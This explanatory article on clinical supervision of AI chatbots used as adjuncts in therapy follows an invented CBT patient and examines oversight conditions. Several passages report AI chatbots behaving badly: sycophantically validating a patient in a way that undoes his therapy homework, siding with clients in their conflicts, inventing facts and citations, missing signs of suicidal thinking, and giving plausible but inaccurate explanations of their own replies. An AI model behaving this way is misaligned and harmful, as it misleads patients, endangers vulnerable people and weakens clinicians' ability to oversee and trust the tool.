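# Clinical supervision of AI tools used as adjuncts in mental health care

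## AI tools, therapy and clinical supervision: the background

Clinical supervision of AI tools in mental health care is a licensed professional's oversight of software used in a patient's treatment. The software may be a chatbot that guides the patient through an exercise, or a program that drafts notes from session recordings. It is an adjunct tool when a named clinician, called the treating clinician, directs and remains responsible for the care in which it is used. An AI system that conducts counselling with no clinician responsible for the person's care is an autonomous counsellor.

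Long before these AI tools existed, the mental health professions used "supervision" to mean a senior clinician's oversight of another practitioner's work with patients. How far the word applies to a chatbot depends on what happens in a course of therapy and on how the chatbot produces its replies.

### A course of cognitive behavioural therapy

Cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT) is a structured talking therapy for anxiety, depression and other problems. It is based on the idea that thoughts, feelings and behaviour keep one another going, so a patient who tests a frightening thought, or stops acting on it, can weaken the whole pattern.

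Colin, an invented patient, is a 41-year-old payroll clerk who worries for hours a day about mistakes at work. He rereads emails up to ten times before sending them, asks colleagues whether he has upset anyone, and sleeps badly. His doctor refers him to Dr Ferris, a licensed psychologist.

The first one or two appointments are for assessment. Ferris asks what triggers Colin's worry and how he responds, and also asks about his health, medication, drinking, earlier treatment and any thoughts of suicide. Together they write a formulation, a working account of what keeps the problem going. In Colin's case, checking an email relieves the worry for a few minutes, so he believes the checking was necessary.

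Weekly sessions of about fifty minutes follow, usually eight to twenty of them. A session starts with an agenda and a review of the past week's homework, moves to one or two problems, and ends with a new task. Much of the homework is written. In a thought record, Colin notes a situation, the thought that came with it, how strongly he believed it, the evidence for and against it, and a more balanced version. Other tasks are behavioural experiments. Colin predicts that if he sends five emails after reading each only once, at least one will bring a complaint, then he sends them and records what happens.

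At the next session Ferris compares the prediction with the result. Homework that went wrong is often the most useful thing a patient brings in. If Colin sent only two emails, she wants to know why, because forgetting the task, misunderstanding it and finding it too frightening call for different responses.

A session takes up about one of the week's 168 hours. For the time between sessions, Ferris gives Colin a chatbot that her clinic has licensed. It prompts him to fill in each column of the thought record, reminds him of the experiment and stores the conversations where Ferris can read them. This is between-session support, which means help with exercises, reflection or skills in the days between appointments.

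### The PHQ-9 and the GAD-7

Before each session Colin also fills in two questionnaires. The PHQ-9 (Patient Health Questionnaire) has nine items on symptoms of depression, and the GAD-7 (Generalized Anxiety Disorder scale) has seven on symptoms of anxiety. He rates each item by how often the symptom bothered him over the past two weeks, from 0 ("not at all") to 3 ("nearly every day"). The score for each questionnaire is the sum of its ratings.

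| Severity | PHQ-9 (0–27) | GAD-7 (0–21) |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | 0–4 | 0–4 |
| Mild | 5–9 | 5–9 |
| Moderate | 10–14 | 10–14 |
| Moderately severe | 15–19 | no such band |
| Severe | 20–27 | 15–21 |

Colin starts with a score of 14 on the GAD-7, which indicates moderate anxiety, and 8 on the PHQ-9, which indicates mild depressive symptoms. A diagnosis requires an interview, but clinicians commonly treat a score of 10 or more on either scale as a reason to look closer. The National Health Service's talking-therapy programme in England counts a change as reliable only if it is at least six points on the PHQ-9 or four on the GAD-7, so a fall from 14 to 12 on the GAD-7 could simply reflect a quiet fortnight at work. Many chatbot trials use these scores to measure benefit.

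The ninth item on the PHQ-9 concerns thoughts of being better off dead or of self-harm. A patient can score a total of 4, which is in the lowest band, and still have marked "several days" for this item. Clinicians therefore read that answer separately from the total.

### Scripted and generative chatbots

A scripted chatbot follows a decision tree and delivers text that people wrote beforehand. If the patient picks "worried about work", for example, it shows a set message and then offers three buttons. Some scripted products accept free typing and use software to sort it into a branch. The software can choose the wrong branch, and the patient then gets a reply that doesn't fit what they typed. But every sentence that could reach Colin exists before he opens the program, so Ferris could read them all and be sure that any she removed would never appear.

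A large language model has no such list. Developers train it on enormous amounts of text to predict which words come next, and it composes each reply word by word from the conversation so far and the vendor's instructions. Its replies fit what the patient wrote far better than a decision tree's do, but they also vary. Most products build some chance into the choice of words, so Colin could type the same sentence twice and get two different replies. Testers can find common faults by trying thousands of conversations in advance, but they can't read every possible reply, and they have to start again when the vendor switches to a newer model. In some designs, a model interprets the patient's message and then selects a prewritten reply, which is less flexible but gives clinicians a text they can check.

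Sycophancy and hallucination are two faults of AI tools that matter particularly in therapy. *Artificial Intelligence and Psychotherapy* (2026), a work-group report from the Society for the Advancement of Psychotherapy, a division of the American Psychological Association, defines sycophancy as a tendency to give excessively validating and agreeable responses, and hallucination as fabricated misinformation.

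Sycophancy is hard to spot because it looks like kindness. Suppose Colin types on Thursday that the month-end payroll run is different, that a mistake there would really matter, and that surely he should check those emails properly. A sycophantic tool would reply that this sounds sensible and that he knows his job best. That reply cancels the experiment Ferris set, and no filter for dangerous language would stop it.

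AI tools tend to agree with users partly because developers tune models on people's ratings of answers, and people tend to rate agreement highly. Jodi Halpern, a bioethicist at the University of California, Berkeley, also blames the business model. In the Los Angeles Times' *As AI ‘therapists’ dish out advice*, she argued that companies use praise and agreement, among other things, to maximise engagement.

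In *Real therapists cite dangers of AI counseling*, Furbay recounts a small test that suggests what checking a chatbot's advice requires. The therapist Alli Spotts-De Lazzer asked a chatbot about her own problems with communication and boundaries. It kept steering her from "I" statements towards "you" statements, which can sound like accusations. Its suggestions improved once she used her professional expertise to narrow her prompts. One therapist's trial proves little about chatbots in general, but Colin doesn't have the expertise she relied on.

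A model can also invent facts. It might tell Colin, as confidently as it says everything else, that worry like his usually clears within three weeks. The Society for the Advancement of Psychotherapy's work group lists fabricated citations and plausible but contraindicated recommendations among the typical failures of these systems. It adds that a psychologist cannot spot an omission without knowing what should be there. Omissions can be more serious than invented facts. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *AI and Mental Health Care* cites an analysis in which generative chatbots that people were using as therapists frequently missed signs of suicidal thinking.

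### Clinical supervision before AI

In its original sense, clinical supervision means that a licensed psychologist, counsellor or social worker meets regularly, often weekly, with someone who is still training or not yet licensed, and takes responsibility for the standard of that person's work. British counselling and CBT bodies expect members to stay in supervision after they qualify, for as long as they see patients, while licensed psychologists in the United States mostly move to voluntary consultation with colleagues.

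Supervisors most often work from the supervisee's own account of a case. They also read notes, follow questionnaire scores across a caseload, listen to recordings and sometimes watch sessions live. The choice of material affects which problems they notice. On a recording, a supervisor might hear a trainee warmly reassure an anxious patient six times in an hour, and so feed the patient's habit of seeking reassurance. The trainee would probably have left this out of their own account because they had not noticed it. A supervisor with five trainees hears only a fraction of their sessions and relies on the trainees to bring the cases that worry them.

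Textbooks usually give supervision three functions, and many use the terms of the British counselling trainer Brigid Proctor. The normative function is to check that the work is safe, ethical and competent, and to step in when it is not. The formative function is to teach. For example, a supervisor might stop a session recording when the trainee reassures the patient for the fourth time, and ask what else the trainee could have said. The restorative function is to support practitioners, who spend the week with other people's distress and may need help to carry on working, for instance after a patient's suicide.

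Supervision depends on candour. Trainees who are afraid of their supervisor will hide mistakes, and quality control then fails along with the rest of supervision. This is why the profession puts weight on the supervisory alliance, the working trust between supervisor and trainee. According to the Society for the Advancement of Psychotherapy, writers have described this alliance as the heart of supervision for more than five decades. Some programs now use AI to give human trainees feedback on their sessions, which is different from having a person supervise an AI tool.

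### Why the question arose

Patients began using chatbots for their mental health before clinicians had decided whether they should. Estimates of how many do so vary with the group surveyed and the question asked. In February 2026, 10% of US adults used chatbots for emotional support or advice, according to Pew Research Center's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* (2026). Pew's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* (2026) reports that the share ranged from 20% of adults under 30 to 2% of those aged 65 and over.

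Surveys of young people alone give higher figures. In RAND's *Nearly 1 in 5 U.S. Adolescents and Young Adults Use AI Chatbots* (2026), 19.2% of those aged 12 to 21 had used a chatbot for advice or help when sad, angry, nervous or stressed, up from 13.1% a year earlier. A similar share, 19.8%, had received counselling from a professional. Of those who had used a chatbot this way, 92% called the advice somewhat or very helpful, but the researchers were reluctant to take this at face value because chatbots tend to flatter users.

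HealthDay's *One-Third Of Young Adults Have Used AI Chatbots For Mental Health Help* (2026) describes a survey of 1,500 Americans aged 18 to 24, of whom 34% had used a chatbot for mental health support and 27% had done so within the past month. The recent users were 2.2 times as likely as the other respondents to have clinically significant symptoms of depression. Because the survey was taken at a single point in time, it cannot show whether the symptoms or the chatbot use came first.

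Use appears to be much lower in England. *Few teens use AI chatbots for mental health support* (Dolan, 2026) reported on a study of more than 24,000 secondary school students, of whom only 2.7% used chatbots for this purpose, nearly all of them alongside other help. The wording of the questions may explain part of the gap, since a teenager who asks ChatGPT about a bad day is more likely to answer yes to RAND's question than to one about "mental health support". Either way, the American figures can't be assumed to apply to other countries.

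Access to care is part of the explanation. Harvard Gazette's *Mental health chatbots for kids?* (2026) cites a report by the Association for Behavioral Healthcare in which young patients waited four months on average for an initial assessment, therapy or management of psychiatric prescriptions. The article does not name the region this average covers, so it should not be treated as a figure for the whole United States. Cost matters too. In a West Health-Gallup survey covered by HealthDay (2026), 27% of people who had recently used AI for physical or mental health information said they did not want to pay for a doctor's visit, and 14% said they could not.

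The American Psychological Association surveyed 1,242 licensed US psychologists in April 2026 for *Psychologists say patients are turning to chatbots as mental health professionals*. More than three-quarters had patients who discussed AI in therapy. A third (33%) said that patients used it to assist with their treatment, and 35% said that patients used it as an additional mental health professional. Only 6.3% of the psychologists invited completed the survey, and those whose patients used AI may have been more likely to respond, so the true shares could be lower. In Sweden, Vernmark and Andersson (2026) also found, in *Generative AI Adoption Among Swedish Psychologists and Psychology Master’s Students*, that 44.6% of respondents had patients or clients who used generative AI for mental health purposes.

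Clinicians' own use of AI is uneven. In the Swedish survey, 30.5% used generative AI at work daily or weekly, mostly to look things up and check facts, while more than a third had never used it at work. The American Psychiatric Association (2026) surveyed more than 2,000 psychiatrists in the United States and Canada and found that 40% had not used AI in their practice. The psychiatrists were split on its merits, with 40% thinking AI-assisted treatment riskier than traditional strategies and 38% thinking that AI would make professionals more effective.

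*Psychologists warn of risks as AI use for mental health rises 49%* (Newton, 2026) reported a British Psychological Society poll of 197 psychologists, counsellors and psychotherapists, 88% of whom raised concerns about the lack of oversight. The poll is small, but clinicians do not see much of the use. TechTarget, a trade publication, described a survey in which only 35% of respondents had used a digital mental health tool that a healthcare provider recommended or prescribed, and RAND found that 63% of the young chatbot users in its study had told nobody. Clinicians who want to know about a client's use therefore have to ask. When Ferris asks in the third session, Colin says that he has been putting the same worries to ChatGPT on his phone as well as to the clinic's chatbot. Ferris did not set up the ChatGPT conversations and cannot read them.

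## The difference between an adjunct and an autonomous counsellor

Colin can type the same worry into the clinic's chatbot and ChatGPT, and he may get much the same reply. Only the clinic's chatbot is an adjunct tool, because of the care around the software. Four tests show the difference.

The first test is whether a named clinician is responsible for the patient's care, including the tool's part in it. Ferris is responsible for Colin's treatment, and she chose the clinic's chatbot as one part of it.

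The second is who makes the consequential decisions, meaning those that change the course of treatment or could endanger the patient if wrong. These include diagnosis, choosing or ending a treatment, changing a medicine and responding to suicidal thoughts. The clinic's chatbot can pick which column of the thought record to prompt next, but only Ferris can decide with Colin that he is well enough to stop treatment.

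The third is whether human treatment goes on alongside the tool. Because Ferris sees Colin every week, a bad exchange with the chatbot on Thursday can come up at his next appointment. Medication reviews with a doctor would also count, although the doctor would probably hear less about the chatbot.

The last test is whether anyone can stop or change the tool for a particular patient. Ferris can remove an exercise from Colin's chatbot without changing her other patients' versions. She would not have that control if the vendor could only withdraw the product from everyone at once.

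A tool is clearly an adjunct if it passes all four tests and clearly an autonomous counsellor if it fails all four. If it passes only some, the deciding test is whether a clinician is responsible for the care, because only a responsible clinician has a duty to correct failures on the other three.

### Why the label does not settle it

In March 2024 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cleared Rejoyn, a prescription smartphone app for depression made by the drug company Otsuka. The clearance documents (FDA, 2024) describe it as "an adjunct to clinician-managed outpatient care". *Decoding FDA Labeling of Prescription Digital Therapeutics* lists similar wording for other apps, including DaylightRx, which treats generalised anxiety disorder "as an adjunct to usual care".

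Such wording sets a condition for prescribing the app, but it does not specify a clinician. The app runs the same way whether the patient's doctor sees them every fortnight or has not spoken to them for months. The word "adjunct" also does not indicate who will make the decisions or whether the doctor can adjust the app.

Consumer chatbots often disclaim therapy in their descriptions while their names suggest it. *Evaluating the Quality of Psychotherapy Conversational Agents* found two chatbots with "CBT" in their titles that showed no CBT principles in conversation. None of the chatbots tested claimed to provide actual therapy.

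Clinicians have to ask how each patient uses a chatbot, because two patients can use the same product differently. *How to Counsel Patients About Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots*, a short clinical guide, recommends finding out whether the patient uses it to support self-management between visits or to replace human care.

### Who talks to the patient, and how much the software does

*Key Considerations for Incorporating Conversational AI in Psychotherapy* (Miner, Shah and colleagues, 2019) sets out four arrangements of humans and AI and estimates what each would change.

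| Arrangement | What the AI does | Access to care | Quality | Clinician–patient relationship |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans only | Nothing | Unchanged | Established | No disruption |
| Human delivered, AI informed | Listens to sessions and reports symptoms or techniques | Unchanged | Potentially improved | Potentially disrupted |
| AI delivered, human supervised | Talks to patients to diagnose or treat them, with a clinician overseeing | Improved, but limited scalability | Unknown | Likely disrupted |
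| AI only | Talks to patients with no expectation of supervision | Improved, with no limit from human attention | Unknown | Nonexistent |

They used "disrupted" to mean changed, for better or worse. The row for human-supervised AI covers two different arrangements. In one, a clinician screens the patient and gives the AI a specific task, as Ferris does with the thought record. In the other, the AI is the patient's first contact and a clinician supervises the conversations. That clinician may never have met the patient, so this arrangement can have a supervisor but no treating clinician.

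*Large language models could change the future of behavioral healthcare* (Stade, Wiltsey Stirman and colleagues, 2024) proposed stages of development for AI and compared them with those of driverless cars. Assistive AI does small, concrete jobs, like automatic emergency braking. Collaborative AI does much of the work while a human watches and can override it, like adaptive cruise control. Fully autonomous AI works without a human, like a car that drives itself.

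Their example is CBT for insomnia. An assistive tool collects the patient's sleep diary for the past week. A collaborative tool uses the diary to draft a summary, an explanation of the treatment and a new sleep schedule, which the therapist corrects before discussing them with the patient. An autonomous tool delivers the whole course of treatment without a therapist tailoring it first. Each stage has its own drawback. Supervising an assistive tool takes up the therapist's time, busy therapists may fail to check a collaborative tool's drafts, and an autonomous tool could miss a risk of suicide.

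Stade and colleagues expected structured treatments like this one to reach the later stages first. They were unsure whether full autonomy would ever be safe, or whether it was an appropriate goal. One of their examples is a patient with post-traumatic stress disorder who lives in a high-crime neighbourhood and is afraid to leave the house. The standard treatment is to practise going out, but someone has to work out which of the patient's fears are accurate.

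In Stanford HAI's *A Blueprint for Using AI in Psychotherapy* (2023), Johannes Eichstaedt, who co-wrote the proposal, said that engineers and therapists should solve all the problems of one stage before moving to the next, and that this would take decades. The surveys of chatbot use show that patients did not wait for these stages to be completed.

The stages also differ from the four tests in that they measure how much of the work the software does. A simple scripted chatbot that does very little may still be the only help a person has.

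### Four hard cases

Colin's ChatGPT conversations are the first hard case. Until he mentioned them to Ferris, ChatGPT worked as an autonomous counsellor alongside his therapy. Two of the tests seem to favour calling it an adjunct, because Ferris is responsible for his care and his weekly sessions continue. But she could not answer for conversations she did not know about, and no one could stop or adjust them on his behalf. If ChatGPT had told him that his worry was a heart condition, or that he no longer needed therapy, no clinician would have reviewed the advice.

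It is probably common for clients to use chatbots without telling their therapist. *Exploring Real-World Use of AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* includes a survey of first-year applied psychology students. Of the 42 chatbot users who were or had been in treatment, 35 had not told their therapist. Half of the 42 had already finished treatment, and some of them may have started using chatbots only afterwards. *The Parallel Consultation*, a literature review, concludes that low disclosure is well documented but that its effects on diagnosis, treatment and the therapeutic relationship are still hypothetical.

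Disclosure only partly changes the classification. Ferris can now agree with Colin on what he will use ChatGPT for, and ask him to bring any exchange that bothered him. She still can't change the product or see what he leaves out.

Rejoyn is a harder case because a clinician does prescribe it. For six weeks the patient does memory exercises with pictures of emotional faces and watches short lessons based on CBT. Only the difficulty of the exercises varies, so the program makes no consequential decisions. The clearance covers only adults who take antidepressants under a clinician's care. Yet the app has no portal for the clinician, does not monitor symptoms and cannot alert the prescriber. The doctor can tell the patient to stop using it but has no other control over it.

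Patients may also receive little human treatment alongside the app. *Supporting the Primary Outcomes of the Mirai Trial* (Hudgens, Purnajo and colleagues, 2026), some of whose authors work for Otsuka, reports that the main trial excluded anyone who had had psychotherapy in the 90 days before screening. "Adjunct" here means alongside a drug. According to Otsuka's *Rejoyn Digital Brochure*, a therapist can also recommend the app and send the patient to a telehealth company for a $29 virtual consultation, so the prescriber may be a stranger to the patient. The company offers support calls from a nurse, but patients who get worse are to contact a professional or the emergency services themselves.

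Rejoyn is an adjunct if someone really is looking after the patient's depression, but no clinician supervises the app. Trial staff kept a closer watch, phoning or seeing participants every week of the six-week treatment period and following up those who missed sessions. In Otsuka's summary of the results, published by the FDA, 6 of 187 people using Rejoyn had clinically important suicidality during those weeks, against 9 of 186 using a sham app. These figures give no sign that the app causes harm, but at that rate about 3 users in 100 would need someone to notice they are suicidal. The trial had already excluded people at high risk of suicide, as the psychiatry resident Julia Tartaglia pointed out in Psychiatric News' *Rejoyn*. In ordinary use, the prescriber finds out only if the patient speaks up or happens to have an appointment.

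The measured benefit was small. Depression scores fell by 1.78 points more with Rejoyn than with the sham app on a 60-point scale, a difference that just missed statistical significance (p = 0.0568; threshold 0.049). A supporting analysis of everyone who entered the trial found a difference of 2.12 points (p = 0.0211).

In the third case, a university gives people with depression a chatbot that composes its own replies, and staff read the messages afterwards. The staff are responsible for the safety of the study and can phone a participant or withdraw them. But nobody on the team is treating the participants, and the chatbot chooses the topic and the technique. Unless a participant also has a therapist, the chatbot is an autonomous counsellor with safety monitoring. Results from such a study can't show how the chatbot would perform without monitoring or what it would add to a therapist's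 work.

The last case is a tool that a clinic offers to people on its waiting list. *Conversational AI should fill the white space in mental health care* (Kabrel, Stade and colleagues, 2026) describes how this could work before the clinic has assigned a therapist. Intake coordinators would get an automatic alert when a patient's symptom scores or signs of risk passed a threshold, and the eventual therapist would receive a summary before the first session. Although these patients have no human treatment yet, the tool is an adjunct if the clinic names a licensed professional who is responsible for them and can act on an alert, because the service has then begun to look after them. If alerts went to a shared inbox instead, the tool would be an autonomous counsellor.

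### The argument for adjunct use only

Some clinicians and researchers hold that generative tools should be used only as adjuncts in treating patients. They argue that these tools make rare but serious errors, that a clinician who knows the patient can prevent or limit those errors, and that the harm avoided outweighs the loss of access to care.

The American Academy of Arts and Sciences asked several experts whether there must always be a human in the loop. Nicholas Jacobson, whose trial of the chatbot Therabot involved human monitoring, listed harmful replies, missed crises, bias and unhealthy dependence among the risks. He gave no rates, though they matter a great deal. If one conversation in 10,000 went dangerously wrong, a clinic with fifty patients might never see a case, while a product with a million conversations a week would produce a hundred every week.

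The objection is that human therapists make serious errors too. The psychologist Robert Levenson warned in the same collection that people give too much weight to horrifying events and ignore base rates, and he wanted the rate of such events for chatbots compared with the rate for therapists. Stade and colleagues also reject a standard of perfection that humans do not reach, although they call a missed mention of suicidality unacceptable and a wrong name for the patient's partner tolerable. They are right that chatbots should be compared with therapists, but until someone does this, the fact that therapists make serious errors is no reason to think that chatbots would make fewer.

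A clinician's supervision works best against errors that take days to do damage. If the chatbot agrees that Colin should recheck his month-end emails, Ferris can see at the next session that he dropped the experiment, and she can set it again. She also prevents some errors by keeping the tool away from patients with psychosis or active thoughts of suicide. She can do much less about a harmful reply that reaches a desperate patient at two in the morning.

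Clinicians also have limited attention. Levenson mentions fatigue, and Stade and colleagues expect therapists to check less carefully if employers raise their caseloads because they have AI to help. Kabrel and colleagues consider reading full transcripts neither feasible nor necessary, and would instead give therapists weekly summaries written by the AI. Summaries save time, but a system that missed the importance of a remark during the conversation may well leave it out of the summary too.

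The argument is weakest in its weighing of harm against access, because for many people no clinician is available. Kabrel and colleagues put the average delay for care in the United States at around seven weeks and the wait for psychotherapy in Germany at four to five months, and they cite research in which patients generally deteriorated while they waited. They write that at many points in the system, "the best available human" is nobody. Requiring a treating clinician for every generative tool doesn't help people who can't get a clinician, and may leave them with ChatGPT.

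Defenders of the rule can answer that people with no clinician also have nobody to notice when a chatbot goes wrong. They can also cite patients' wishes. In *Artificial intelligence conversational agents in mental health*, an interview study, a majority of participants (11 people) found AI without human involvement unacceptable, and many wanted AI combined with therapy from a person. But a preference for both is little help in deciding what someone should do if they can have only one.

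Together, the three premises justify keeping generative tools within a clinician's care by default wherever a clinician is available. They are much less convincing as a reason to deny a low-risk tool to someone with mild symptoms and a five-month wait for care.

### The case for autonomous use

The best case for autonomous counsellors comes from Hank Greely, a law professor who calls himself a general sceptic about AI. He told the American Academy of Arts and Sciences that AI's promoters should have to show that it is at least as good as care with a human in the loop. If they can, he argued, no human should be required in its direct use. He also did not rule out that some treatments work better when no human can interfere.

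This matters in practice for several reasons. In the United States, supervision mostly ends with licensing, so human therapists are less closely supervised than patients might assume. The Academy cites a survey in which one in four Americans preferred a chatbot to a human therapist, although that preference doesn't show whether chatbots help people get better. Miner and colleagues cite an experiment in which people reported mental health symptoms more openly to a conversational AI than to a human listener, though in another study people were more reluctant to report binge drinking to a conversational AI than on a questionnaire. Someone who would never tell Ferris about a problem might disclose it only to a chatbot.

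The psychiatrist Daniel Barron would decide how much human oversight an AI needs task by task, comparing it with how humans do the same job. He thinks that software could confidently give out standard information on sleep, but that a definitive diagnosis needs significant human oversight.

Arthur Kleinman, a psychiatrist and anthropologist, disagrees with all of this and says that a human must always be in the loop, mainly because no one has shown that AI can evaluate its own workings without bias. That is a good reason for outside experts to test every product, but it doesn't follow that each patient needs a clinician. Jacobson's objection is stronger. He regards fully autonomous AI therapy as a possible future goal, but he wrote that no generative AI was yet ready to treat diagnosed conditions independently, because the evidence of safety did not exist. Greely's condition could be met one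 day, but by Jacobson's account it had not been met yet.

### AI in the gaps around therapy

Kabrel and colleagues draw on both positions. They argue that developers have concentrated on imitating the therapist, although patients spend most of their time without one. In their illustrative year, a patient waits three months, has weekly therapy for three and spends six in aftercare. Three of the paper's five authors also worked on the staged proposal of 2024, so the agreement between the two papers is not independent support.

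One proposal is to use conversational AI when people are not seeing a therapist. Before people need therapy, it could teach them about stress and sleep or screen them at a doctor's visit. While they are on a waiting list, it could explain what therapy involves and offer simple exercises, and between sessions it could help with homework. After discharge, when the patient may no longer have a therapist, it could check for signs of relapse.

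The definition requires a human in the loop throughout, meaning that a qualified clinician or care coordinator remains responsible for the patient, people can review and act on what the AI produces, and AI alone makes no clinically consequential decision. These conditions match the tests of responsibility and decisions. The definition does not require the patient to be receiving human treatment at the same time, so it also covers AI used while patients are on a waiting list or in aftercare.

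They also accept some products that run without such oversight, including Rejoyn, reSET-O for opioid use disorder, and several of the apps that doctors in Germany can prescribe. A clinician prescribes the app, and the patient then uses it largely unmonitored. They see these fixed programs as complementary to open-ended generative tools, which they want kept within a clinician-managed relationship in the near term. The distinction is reasonable, since people can examine a fixed program in full before a patient sees it. But they describe the safety of the unmonitored products as "established", which overstates the evidence for Rejoyn, because its safety record comes from a trial with weekly human contact.

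The wider proposal also goes beyond its evidence. Kabrel and colleagues say that a health system with integrated conversational AI will "demonstrably" be better than one without, but they base this on preliminary work and call for trials of prevention, between-session and aftercare tools. They are more careful about staffing. Many of the checks would fall to coordinators and intake workers, who in many systems are already overstretched, badly paid and quick to leave. Kabrel and colleagues write that unless someone pays for these workers' time, the bottleneck just moves to them from the clinicians.

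## What it means for a clinician to supervise software

The Association of State and Provincial Psychology Boards (ASPPB), whose members license psychologists in the United States and Canada, lists a supervisor's duties in its *Supervision Guidelines* (2020). The guidelines assume that the supervisee is a person, and they make supervisors responsible for monitoring clients' care, ensuring the quality of the work, overseeing every part of the service and mentoring the supervisee. An article in the Psychotherapy Bulletin makes the same assumption and adds gatekeeping, which means judging whether a supervisee is fit to practise independently.

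### A trainee and a chatbot make the same mistake

Suppose Ferris also supervises a trainee, Priya, who tells an anxious patient it is sensible to double-check important emails. The same week, the clinic's chatbot tells Colin much the same thing.

Monitoring carries over well from supervising people to supervising software. Ferris hears about Priya's remark only if Priya recorded the session or thought to mention it, whereas the chatbot's vendor stores every word of Colin's conversation, with nothing left out for fear of a bad report. But Priya might also go to Ferris because something about a patient bothered her, while a chatbot flags a problem only if the vendor has built an alert for it.

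The teaching part of supervision hardly carries over to software. Priya can take a correction and apply it with this patient and, years later, with others. The psychiatrist Daniel Barron told the American Academy of Arts and Sciences that he is a better clinician than he was five years ago because he chooses to learn from his patients and his own decisions, and that current AI tools struggle to improve themselves in this way. If Ferris types a correction into Colin's chatbot, the model may follow it for the rest of that conversation, or for longer if the product keeps notes on each patient, but the correction usually doesn't change the underlying model. To change what other patients get, she has to report the fault to the vendor and hope that its staff act on it.

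The vendor can also change the tool without asking the clinician. *Scalable Oversight for AI in Mental Health* (Scult, Havlik and colleagues, 2026) reports that Grow Therapy, a US company with a coaching chatbot for use between sessions, tests new instructions to its model by comparing them with the current version in live use. Three of the paper's five authors work for the company. During such a test, two patients of the same therapist could be using different versions, so the therapist couldn't safely judge one patient's chatbot by the other's transcripts.

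This weakens gatekeeping too. When Ferris approves a chatbot, she can vouch only for the version she tried, whereas Priya will keep the skills that Ferris vouches for when she signs off her training. Ferris can still turn a product down. The work group of the Society for the Advancement of Psychotherapy advises clinicians to evaluate a tool before it becomes embedded in their practice, because declining it is far easier than removing it.

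Ferris will also want to know why the mistake happened. Priya's answer may be incomplete, but it could reveal that she misread the patient or that the patient's distress made her anxious. A chatbot will also answer, but its explanation may be convincing and have little to do with how the model produced the earlier reply. Ferris would learn more by entering several versions of Colin's message and comparing the replies.

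Priya has duties of her own. She can refuse an instruction that would harm her patient, and she could lose her career if she ignored his safety. The Society's work group points out that a model may hold the full record of a patient's sessions but has "nothing at stake in what happens next". Supervisors don't need to give it the support they give trainees, but it can't take any of the responsibility.

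A fault in a model can also affect more people than Priya's habit of reassuring her patients, because it can recur with every patient who raises the same subject. Scult and colleagues report that clinicians who reviewed conversations at Grow Therapy found a pattern of the chatbot siding with clients against the people they were in conflict with. A therapist who saw a single example might have put it down to one clumsy reply. To find faults of this kind, someone has to read conversations from many therapists' patients, which Ferris cannot do.

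Supervising software may be more like supervising a qualified colleague than a trainee. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026) mentions proposals to model AI supervision on that of advanced practice practitioners, such as nurse practitioners. Physicians who supervise these practitioners spend less effort on teaching and more on agreeing what the practitioner may do and checking the work, which is closer to what a clinician can do with software. The comparison fails on responsibility because a nurse practitioner, unlike software, holds a licence and answers for their own decisions.

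### Four conditions for real supervision

Supervising software mainly means checking what it does and stepping in when it goes wrong. A clinic can't make this happen just by naming Ferris as the supervisor on a form. Without transcripts, she would know only what Colin remembered to tell her. If the clinic gave the transcripts to an administrator with no training in CBT, the reply that cancelled Colin's experiment would look kind and reasonable. If Ferris recognised the problem but had no control over the chatbot, it could give Colin the same reply at the next month-end. And if she had access, training and control but no free time, nobody would read the transcripts.

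A clinician supervises a tool only if they can see what it did, are competent to judge it, have the power to change or stop it, and have time to do so.

Other writers list similar requirements for medical AI in general. Duke Health's *Meaningful oversight of medical AI beyond human in the loop* summarises a commentary by van de Sande, Economou-Zavlanos and van Genderen, who require knowledge of the system, time to assess its outputs, authority to challenge its recommendations and the practical ability to intervene. Ferris could have either of the last two without the other. She might have an off switch but work for a clinic that expects every patient to use the chatbot, or have the clinic's full backing but a product with no off switch. *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* adds that clinicians must be able to carry on safely when the system is unavailable, and for Colin, paper thought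 records would be enough.

A supervising clinician needs to understand the software as well as the therapy. Van Voorst's *Challenges and Limitations of Human Oversight in Ethical Artificial Intelligence Implementation* analysed roundtable discussions with 121 clinicians and 35 ethicists and engineers, and found that oversight got worse when clinicians lacked digital literacy. Clinicians also need to know what the tool is designed to achieve. Nicholas Jacobson, of the Therabot trial, told the Academy that the tool and the rest of the treatment must share an orientation and targets. He compared this to the coordination needed when several outpatient providers see the same patient, and said that most therapists won't do it. In Colin's case, Ferris wants him to send an email and put up with the doubt. A chatbot that teaches him to breathe slowly until the doubt goes away would undermine her treatment,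 even though plenty of therapists teach slow breathing.

*Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* (2026) reports that AI systems working alone can outperform humans who have access to the same systems on complex medical reasoning tasks. This seriously challenges the idea that a competent human improves the result. If the same held for therapy, a clinician's corrections might make the chatbot worse. The article accepts that such tests don't reflect the breadth or depth of clinical practice, and they also leave out what Ferris knows about Colin. She can judge the chatbot's advice about emails without reasoning better than the model in general, because she set the experiment and remembers why Colin found it hard.

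Time is the condition services can most easily neglect. Abulibdeh and colleagues (2026) argue in *Who's really in the loop?* that time pressure, automation bias and institutional constraints often reduce human oversight in health care to superficial reviews and cursory approvals. This could happen to Ferris, because if 20 of her patients used the chatbot three times a week and each transcript took five minutes to read, she would need about five hours a week just to read them.

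The psychologist meets most of the conditions for supervising Colin's use of the chatbot. She can read his conversations, knows his treatment and can remove an exercise, although she can't alter the model. She can probably find ten minutes before his appointment, but she may not have that time for each of her other 19 patients. The clinic could then truthfully tell all 20 patients that a psychologist has access to their conversations, even if nobody was supervising the chatbot for some of them.

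ChatGPT is different, even now that Colin has told her about it. In *AI-assisted therapy*, the psychiatrist Sabet-Sharghi (2026) describes an approach she could follow. He has patients work out with a clinician what problem they want to understand before they take it to an AI tool. They treat the tool's output as material to question or discard, and go over it with him at follow-up visits, where he corrects distortions. He calls this supervision and considers it the central therapeutic act.

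His approach makes good use of his competence and the appointment time. But like Ferris with ChatGPT, he sees only what patients show him and can't change the tool. He says clinicians who are actively involved can correct AI output in real time, yet a review at the next visit may come weeks after the patient acted on the advice. He supervises the patient's use of the tool, which may well be worth doing, though his essay is an opinion piece and gives no results.

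### Two meanings of "human in the loop"

The phrase "human in the loop" appears often in papers on clinical AI, but its meaning varies. Scult and colleagues use it to mean that a human expert reviews every AI output, which they reject as unworkable for chatbots used between sessions. Kabrel and colleagues, as their definition of adjunct care showed, mean that a clinician or coordinator stays responsible for the patient without watching every exchange.

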